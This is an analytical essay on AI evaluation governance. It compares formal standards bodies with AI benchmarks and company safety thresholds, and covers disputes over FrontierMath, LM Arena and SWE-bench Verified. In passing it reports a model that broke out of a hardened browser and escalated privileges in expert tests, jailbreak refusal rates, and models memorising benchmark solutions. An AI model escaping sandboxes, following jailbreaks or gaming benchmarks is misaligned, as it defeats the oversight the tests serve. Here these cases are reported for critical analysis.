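A test's framework matters more once others accept it as the proper way to measure something. A *standard*, in the strict sense, is a documented requirement or method that a recognised body has agreed through a set procedure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies and officials talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, although nobody has agreed them in this way.

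Their argument starts from why people follow standards. Most standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer adopts one because it trusts the people who made it. It trusts them because they were experts in the subject and followed a procedure in which producers, customers and regulators could object.

In most industries, the standard comes before the evaluation. A laboratory testing a bicycle helmet checks it against a limit that a committee has already set. In AI, the evaluation comes first, often with no agreed requirement behind it. New benchmarks keep appearing, with little consensus about which ones suit which purpose, so a company can choose those that make its model look good. Baack and colleagues found that most advertised benchmarks appear in only one developer's announcements, which supports this point.

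Abdu and Jacobs note that OpenAI describes its work on child safety as "creating industry-wide standards", and that the US government put the word "Standards" into the new name of its testing centre, CAISI, whose main work is evaluation. People who accept a benchmark as a standard will tend to accept the people who wrote it as standard setters, so an engineer who writes a test of election misinformation comes to seem an expert on elections. Abdu and Jacobs conclude that decisions about privacy, child safety or elections pass from people who know those subjects to people who know AI, without the procedure that would entitle the AI experts to decide.

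The claim about language has the weakest support because it rests on selected quotations, at least one of which can be read differently. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that the testing of AI systems was in its infancy, far behind that of aeroplanes and cars, and needed public money. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation. Amodei was also admitting that the tests were not ready to serve as standards, and by November 2026 he was proposing to put testing into law.

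People usually need practice measuring something before they can agree on how to measure it, so an evaluation is not flawed merely because it precedes a standard. The harm comes when others treat an early attempt as settled, and the case against doing so depends on how much better the formal procedure is.

### ISO and the accounting board

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country. Work on a standard begins only if a majority of the members taking part in the relevant committee approve the proposal and at least five of them nominate experts. A working group of these experts drafts the text by consensus. Under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the experts act in a personal capacity and do not speak for the national bodies that appointed them.

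The national bodies then vote on the finished draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A draft that fails goes back to the committee. The votes on the proposal, the draft and the final text together take eight months, and a complete standard usually takes about three years.

National bodies sometimes vote a draft down. In September 2007 they rejected ISO/IEC 29500, a file format for office documents that Microsoft had developed. The committee held a meeting to deal with their comments, and the national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that 75 percent of the participating members then voted in favour and 14 percent of all the national bodies voted against, so the format became an international standard. An ISO standard has no legal force unless a law refers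 to it or a contract requires it.

The US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting rules for American companies, gives the vote to seven people instead of national bodies. The trustees of a private foundation appoint them, and they work full-time and must cut ties with former employers. A standard needs four votes to pass. The board publishes a draft for comment, and members who vote against the final version publish their reasons. The process can be even slower than ISO's. The standard on when companies may record revenue, developed with FASB's international counterpart, took from 2002 to 2014. FASB standards bind listed companies because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, recognises them as authoritative.

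Those seven people are subject to political pressure. In 1993 the board proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Many companies objected, and the Senate passed a resolution against the idea, 88 to 9. The board backed down and let companies report the cost in a footnote. It required them to count the expense only in 2004, after the Enron accounting scandal.

### The European standard for AI

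CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and committees, are writing the standards for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requests a standard, and a joint committee called JTC 21 drafts it. Anyone may comment on the draft through a national member during a public enquiry, and the members then hold a formal vote. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained how the standard gains legal force. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

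The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a public enquiry went well, the organisations could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. This saves time, but a company may have to follow a standard before its drafters have answered the objections to it.

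EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be approved. Its formal vote closed in June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and it gained legal effect on October 14, as Digital Policy Alert records. That was 41 months after the Commission's first request. The draft on risk management had reached its public enquiry only in May, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. Lawmakers meanwhile postponed the rules for high-risk systems that the standards were supposed to support. The Council of the EU (2026) cited the delayed standards in its text of the amending law.

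ISO already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which might have saved some of this time. The Commission rejected it as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement because the standard and the Act differed on what risk means and what a management system is for. ISO's management standards mainly address risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, so even between two formal procedures, the outcome depended on who had set the framework.

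The new standard EN 18286 changes very little for the testing of frontier models, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declared that it "changes everything". EN 18286 sets out how companies that provide high-risk systems, such as hiring software, should organise and document their work. The Commission's request covers only the Act's rules for such systems. A separate article of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No harmonised standard yet specifies those protocols. For now, tests that developers and evaluators have written for themselves serve instead, much as Abdu and Jacobs describe.

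### Industry influence and delay

Industry is also powerful inside formal standards bodies, which weakens the contrast with AI evaluations. Abdu and Jacobs concede that large firms have pushed for complicated standards to keep competitors out, and have used funding and committee seats to steer the research behind those standards.

The same dispute arose over JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee. The Commission replied that writing technical standards takes industry expertise. It also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The survey is weak evidence because its results are on a platform that requires a login, an "independent" expert may have paying clients, and a count of members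 doesn't show who wrote the text. The committee's online membership list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

Some facts count against the charge of domination. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, and the EU funds consumer, environmental and trade union groups to take part in standard setting. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

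Industry's influence over standards bodies does not make AI evaluations more legitimate. If companies can sway a standards process that includes national votes, a public enquiry and review by the Commission, they can surely sway an evaluation process that has none of these. Critics of JTC 21 could complain to the Ombudsman and get detailed answers from the Commission, but there is no comparable body for complaints about the scoring in a company's own benchmark.

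The complaint that consensus is too slow for AI is stronger. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured, the time horizon of the best models would grow nearly sixtyfold in the 41 months between the Commission's request and the date EN 18286 takes legal effect. If a committee had fixed a set of coding tasks at the start of that period, the best models would probably have solved nearly all of them by the end.

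A standard can leave out the tasks themselves. A committee could take three years to agree on which harms a test should cover, how to check an automatic marker against human reviewers and what an evaluator must report about elicitation. Evaluators could then change the questions every month. The committee's decisions are mostly about the test's framework, which goes out of date more slowly than the questions.

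Some standard setters are faster than ISO. Abdu and Jacobs describe small consortia of private firms, which emerged around the 1980s and saved time by leaving out most other interested parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, requires only "rough consensus". Under the White House accord, AI companies are to work out best practices among themselves, an arrangement closer to a consortium than to ISO. They may well move fast, but patients, teachers and others affected by the results would have no formal say in which harms to count.

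Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, and they want the public represented in the procedures for both. They also doubt that making evaluations more like standards would remove the politics. That seems right, because deciding whose harms matter is political under any voting rule. The European Ombudsman made a similar point in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, noting that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk AI, beyond technical matters.

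### Dividing the work between governments and companies

Someone has to write the tests for frontier models, even though there are no agreed standards for testing them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues from a workshop involving the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way to divide this work.

They describe four routes. A government institute can write a test itself, which suits secret material and keeps the work independent of AI companies, but costs a lot and does little to help other evaluators grow. It can also write the test jointly with experts it hires, though coordinating them takes time. Governments, foundations or AI companies can pay outside groups to write tests independently. These groups are freer to experiment, but officials find it harder to check the quality of their work. Finally, an AI company can write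 the test itself. It can do so cheaply and knows the model best, but it has an interest in a favourable result.

To choose a route, a government would first ask who is capable of writing the test and then which of the capable candidates is suitable. The memo lists four criteria that concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject knowledge is
- whether the work involves classified information
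- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how well the author's incentives match the public's interest in preventing the harm

The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a government could verify that the finished test works.

Thurnherr and colleagues apply their criteria to three cases. The first is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. They say a government institute should write this test, because the work might require classified information and deep access to the model. The second is a study of whether a model helps people towards a biological weapon using information that is already public. This requires biologists but no classified information, so they say governments should pay several outside groups to design such studies, and perhaps also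 require companies to produce some. The third is a test of hacking ability that uses only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs, for which they recommend the same approach as for the second. The Trump administration took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, which keeps the government's hacking benchmarks classified.

The memo also assumes a study of the second type would be fairly cheap because it involves no long technical process. But the AI Security Institute put such studies in its slowest tier of testing. If the institute is right, cost should carry more weight in that example, and fewer outside groups could do the work without a large grant.

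The criteria can also conflict. Suppose a company could write a good test in one month and a government institute would need six. The company would be the better choice on urgency and the institute on incentives, but the memo doesn't say how to weigh the two. As a partial solution, it suggests that a company might write the test if officials could quickly tell whether it was a bad one. But officials would need much of the same expertise to judge a test as to write one, so this would save a government less effort than it first seems.

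The memo's support for paying outside groups deserves some caution because its authors include staff of two such groups, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Another author is a researcher at the UK institute, which would gain work under the government routes. The memo notes that not every author agrees with every point.

Another of the memo's suggestions addresses the gap that Adan and colleagues describe between designing a test and being able to run it. A government institute could negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators, who would then depend less on contracts with the companies they test. Officials would also see the terms of those contracts and could judge whether anyone was testing for the right risks. But an institute without legal powers has little to bargain with, so companies could still refuse to give the evaluators access.

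## Who sets the thresholds

In the virus example, the company planned to add safeguards if its model scored at least 50 percent. The company is worried about the model becoming able to really help an untrained person make a virus. The 50 percent score, which most people would call the threshold, is only a guess at when that happens. No safeguard stops every misuse, so the company also has to decide how much danger it will accept after adding some.

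The field uses "threshold" for three different things. A *capability threshold* is an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous without safeguards. A *threshold of acceptable risk* is the most danger someone will accept once the safeguards are working. A *proxy score* is a test result that stands in for either of these, such as a model scoring 50 percent on the virologists' questions or a filter blocking 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse.

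According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, companies typically test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, measure how well these work and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A proxy score can mislead in either direction. Contamination can lift a harmless model past 50 percent, while a model that scores 45 may be dangerous because the questions didn't test what it does best. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, therefore adds "alert thresholds", meant to warn staff before a model reaches a dangerous level. If staff then conclude that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they can change the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets a company respond to a warning by changing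 the threshold that triggered it.

### From a written policy to a release

OpenAI first published a threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability in December 2023, 32 months before it suspected that a model had crossed it. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as significantly increasing existing dangers and "Critical" capability as creating a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

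Staff run automated tests to see whether a model fits the description, and they choose an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for deeper work such as red-teaming by experts. It also considers how good the tests were, so it does not decide on scores alone.

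On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model, Astra. Without waiting for a firm finding, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also reported a two-week pause in some training. Both the threshold and the Hugging Face break-in helped prompt that pause.

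OpenAI published the firm finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried about contamination, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and turned an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

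The perfect score on ExploitBench could not show whether the capability threshold had been reached, because the test uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. The expert assessments were much closer to the threshold's written description, but someone at OpenAI still had to decide that a browser and an operating system were enough to represent "many" critical systems. The announcement gives no indicative threshold for any of the tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, had already pointed out that the framework gave no details of its indicative thresholds.

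OpenAI also had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. On its set of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other safeguards, such as automatic monitoring, to catch the rest. It concluded that the safeguards were sufficient but published no refusal rate below which it would have held the model back.

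Under the framework, OpenAI was to respond to a Critical model by halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it stopped some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives September 3 as Astra's release date, 27 days after the first warning. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Sam Altman had already argued for wide release in August, saying he did not think it a good strategy to keep powerful models "to a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). A hacking test can't confirm or refute that opinion about who should have powerful technology.

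### Who decides at each company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names the people responsible more precisely than Google's framework does. It names the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of Anthropic's board.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the thresholds | The board, after consulting the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group approves the description of each danger; leadership has the final decision | No named office |
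| Who decides that a model has crossed one | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | No named office |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The same two people; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on the risks from other companies' models | Leadership, with oversight by a board committee | An "appropriate governance function" |
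| Who may change the thresholds | The chief executive and the officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | "Corporate governance bodies" review changes, at least once a year |

All three companies may consult outside experts, but none gives an outsider a vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's Trust comes closest, since its approval is sometimes necessary.

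The companies also set their thresholds at different levels. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if, among other things, the overall rate of progress doubles, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. If models normally become 9 times better in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, a doubling would make them 81 times better in a year. OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same danger requires either a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. A doubling could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Google's threshold refers to progress "substantially accelerating" and gives no figure.

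Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. A model that outdid all others at persuasion might therefore reach a threshold at Google but would reach none at OpenAI.

Anthropic reworded some of its thresholds in April, May and July 2026. The July change dealt with the case where AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI brings it back to that speed. Research is then going twice as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It deserves credit for publishing each change with its reasons, which lets outsiders see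 that the thresholds have changed, but the people who propose these changes also run the company whose models are approaching the thresholds.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

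On February 24, Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy that dropped the unilateral commitment. The policy kept the capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer obliged the company to stop. It now lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do. A second, more demanding list contains measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, the industry list says developers should make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe with the model. Anthropic's own list includes security projects, closer monitoring and published risk reports, with no guarantee that these would be enough to support such an argument.

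Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, those others would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

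Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both for models that cross the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can contain the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing.

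Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But competition was the most predictable pressure on the original promise. A commitment to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to stop.

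OpenAI and Google also let other companies' behaviour affect how much risk they accept. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk had not meaningfully risen. Google may treat a rival's weak safeguards as evidence that its own release adds little danger. This reasoning can be correct for any one release, but it lets the least careful company influence how much risk the others accept. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted eight company policies with conditions for halting development, including those of all three companies, though the count shows little about how firm those conditions are.

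### How examiners set a pass mark

Professional licensing exams also have to turn a description, "competent to practise", into a number. Many use a method that the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experienced practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, every member estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a member's estimates is the score that member expects the candidate to get, and the average of these scores across the panel is the proposed pass mark.

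On a four-question exam, one panel member might estimate 90, 70, 60 and 40 percent, for an expected score of 2.6 out of 4. If two colleagues arrive at 2.9 and 2.3, the average is 2.6, which makes the pass mark 65 percent. In many versions, the panel then discusses its disagreements, looks at how real candidates did and estimates again. The licensing board usually makes the final decision and can change the pass mark.

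The virologists could try this with their 200 questions by imagining a model that is only just dangerous. An examiner of doctors has probably taught or supervised dozens of young doctors who were barely good enough, but nobody has that kind of experience with barely dangerous models.

The panel could instead imagine a person with just enough skill to make the virus, but that person's score would be a poor basis for a model's threshold. People's skills tend to develop together, so someone who can answer hard questions about growing viruses can usually handle the equipment too. A model may answer questions that a professor can't and still miss something every laboratory technician knows. It also has to explain the work to a beginner, who still has to do it by hand.

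A medical licensing board also has grounds to raise its pass mark if many doctors who barely passed later harm patients. AI developers can't wait for a few catastrophes to check their own thresholds. Unlike candidates for a medical licence, they also choose the mark they have to meet.

### What each mistake costs

Even a good pass mark on an exam fails some competent candidates and passes some incompetent ones. Similarly, a threshold for AI models can hold back safe models and let dangerous ones through. Suppose 10 of 100 tested models are dangerous. Holding models back at a low score, rather than only at a high one, can catch more of those 10 but also hold back more of the 90 safe ones.

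| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed, of 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Safe models wrongly held back, of 90 | 9 | 2.7 on average |

The high threshold wrongly holds back 3 percent of the safe models, so the average number held back is not a whole number. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 2 more dangerous models and holds back 6.3 more safe ones. If a miss does *M* units of harm and a wrongful hold does *H*, the low threshold is better when 2*M* is greater than 6.3*H*, meaning a miss is more than 3.15 times as bad as a wrongful hold.

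Test results can't supply that ratio. Better tests could reduce both kinds of mistake, and more data could show how often each occurs, but neither would show how bad it is to delay a useful medical model by three months compared with releasing one that helps a poisoner.

The choice of threshold also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous, and the tests had the same error rates, the low threshold would catch an average of 0.2 more dangerous models for every 100 tested and hold back 6.93 more safe ones. Missing a dangerous model would then have to be about 35 times as bad as holding back a safe one to justify the low threshold. Two people who agree about how bad each error is could still choose different thresholds because they disagree about how many models are dangerous.

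OpenAI in effect chose a low threshold when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. Waiting for proof would have lowered the risk of delaying a harmless model but raised the risk of mishandling a dangerous one.

### Experts and values

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure people need to be before they accept a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. A factory should demand much stronger evidence that a batch of medicine contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, a biologist who declares a model "safe enough" has made a value judgement, whether or not she notices it.

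Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a claim. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to others. On this view, AI evaluators would estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, and someone with the authority to weigh the consequences would decide what chance is too high.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for publicly approved private evaluators. Lawmakers would set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the people affected are. Evaluators would apply the criteria but would not decide which risks justify regulation. In a pilot programme that Connecticut enacted in May 2026, approved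 evaluators likewise assess systems against risk standards that the state sets.

This seems the right division in principle, because voters can remove lawmakers but not a company's safety team. Experts would still have to track which laboratory questions a dangerous model would answer and how a new jailbreak changes the results, since a legislature can't keep up with either. But the law has to be specific enough for experts to apply. If it only requires "acceptable" risk, whoever interprets that word makes the value judgement.

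OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would share a series of capability thresholds and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Society would decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But OpenAI also suggested a metric, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones, so a lower number is better.

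OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models each give a phrase a 1 in 64 chance, but one reads it as two tokens and the other as three, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predicted the phrase equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring per letter, but perplexity would still miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step before it answers. InfoCom also reported that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Society might choose the limit, but for now OpenAI would decide how to measure models against it.

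### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

American lawmakers have specified in numbers how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the same two figures in the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act.

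The figures have varied from bill to bill, and no scientific discovery explains the changes. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the damage threshold at $500 million and referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. New York's RAISE Act, from Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

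The companies' own definitions differ from the legal ones. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people and destroyed $5 billion of property would be a catastrophe under California law but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, which relies on other safety measures for lesser harms. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, which is ten times California's threshold but a small fraction of OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy doesn't use a number, and the company deals with the legal definitions in separate documents.

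Both legal figures contain value judgements. By treating 50 casualties and $1 billion as equally sufficient, lawmakers implicitly equate one casualty with $20 million, and they count a serious injury the same as a death. The harm must also come from a single incident, so if fraudsters used a model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the $2 billion loss would probably count as 200,000 small incidents.

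SB 53 defines how large a harm must be before a company has to plan for it, but lets the company decide what probability of that harm is acceptable. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. The law does not set those thresholds or forbid a release above some level of risk. Singer and colleagues describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims.

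That probability can reverse the choice between the two thresholds in the earlier table. Suppose wrongly holding back a safe model costs $20 million, and 1 in 20 of the dangerous models that slip through causes $1 billion in damage. A miss then costs $50 million on average, 2.5 times as much as a wrongful hold, and the high threshold is better. If the proportion is 1 in 10, a miss costs 5 times as much as a wrongful hold, and the low threshold is better. Evaluators might one day estimate that proportion, but until then a company that follows the law can choose either threshold and defend it with a plausible guess.

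## Who settles disputes over results

In the virus example, the model scored 48 percent, just below the company's threshold, or 51 percent, just above it, depending on how the company handled 12 faulty questions. An outside evaluator might also object that the company ran the test badly, misread the score, or gave outsiders too little access to the model.

| Dispute | In the virus example | Who has the last word now |
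|---|---|---|
| Is the test sound? | Are 12 of the answers wrong, and what should happen to those questions? | The people who maintain the test, though anyone can stop using it |
| Did the tester run it fairly? | May the model use a search tool? | The operator of a ranking, for that ranking; the developer, for its own announcements |
| What does the result mean? | Could a beginner really make the virus with this model's help? | The developer |
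| Did the evaluator have enough access? | Does the evaluator need a version of the model that doesn't refuse? | The developer |

The people who settle disputes over results can usually do so because they own the test, the ranking or the model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but outside evaluators have no such right of their own.

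### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2 percent, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). At about the same time, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

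An Epoch contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Outsiders also had reason to think that no AI company could see the problems. The discussion in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a November 2024 news article that said the problems were unpublished so that companies could not train on them. Fortune (2025) reported on January 21 that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, had apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had ruled out earlier disclosure.

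Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of that contract. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It also had the solutions, except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement but received only ahead of the o3 announcement.

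OpenAI's access to the solutions does not prove that it trained o3 on them. The 50 reserved problems could help show whether it did, because OpenAI was to receive them without solutions. A model that can solve 25 percent of such problems should get 12 or 13 of the 50 right, while a model at the old level of 2 percent should get one. The set is too small to reveal a modest advantage, because a model with a true rate of 25 percent could easily get anywhere from 7 to 18 right. OpenAI could also hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. Epoch was still finalising the set when it published these terms, so it could not yet use the set to check OpenAI's announced score.

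No outsider judged the dispute over that score. Epoch reviewed its own conduct, admitted a mistake and promised to disclose sponsors and their access to data in future. As FrontierMath's creator, it had authority over the benchmark but had signed much of it away. A university that doubted the score could not rerun the test without permission from the company that reported it.

### Llama 4 on LM Arena

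LM Arena ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's new model, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", but many users assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public. When they tried the public version, they found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the ranked one.

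Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LM Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta replied to the complaints that it experimented with all kinds of versions. In its April 8 ruling, which Willison (2025) reproduced, LM Arena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned the model to please human voters. LM Arena promised to rank the public version too and updated its policies.

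The operator of a ranking can settle disputes over its results on its own authority. But LM Arena had no clear rule to apply to Meta's entry, so it criticised the company and changed the rules for later entrants. It also published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the questions, answers and votes (The Decoder, 2025). The data were probably more useful than the ruling, because readers could judge for themselves whether voters had rewarded better answers or a friendlier tone.

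In one sense the experimental model deserved its rank, since the Arena measures which answers people prefer. But the ranking was unfair because the public could not download the model that had won the votes. Requiring companies to enter the version they release would fix that, though they could still tune that version to please voters. That would raise a different dispute, about whether popularity is a good thing to measure.

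### OpenAI retires a coding test

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI created this set in August 2024 from an older benchmark, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and discarded faulty ones. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI declared the test outdated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

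Its staff had audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a programmer who wrote a correct function under another name would fail.

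If those 82 problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 percent, even if the other 418 had no flaws. The leading score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. Some of this progress may have come from memorized solutions, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI also used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

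OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It had some authority as the set's creator, but it could not make anyone comply. It also had a conflict of interest, because a developer may want to retire a test on which its rivals do well. Its decision is still persuasive because the problems are public, so anyone can look up the function name and check. FrontierMath keeps its problems private, which makes contamination less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the answer key.

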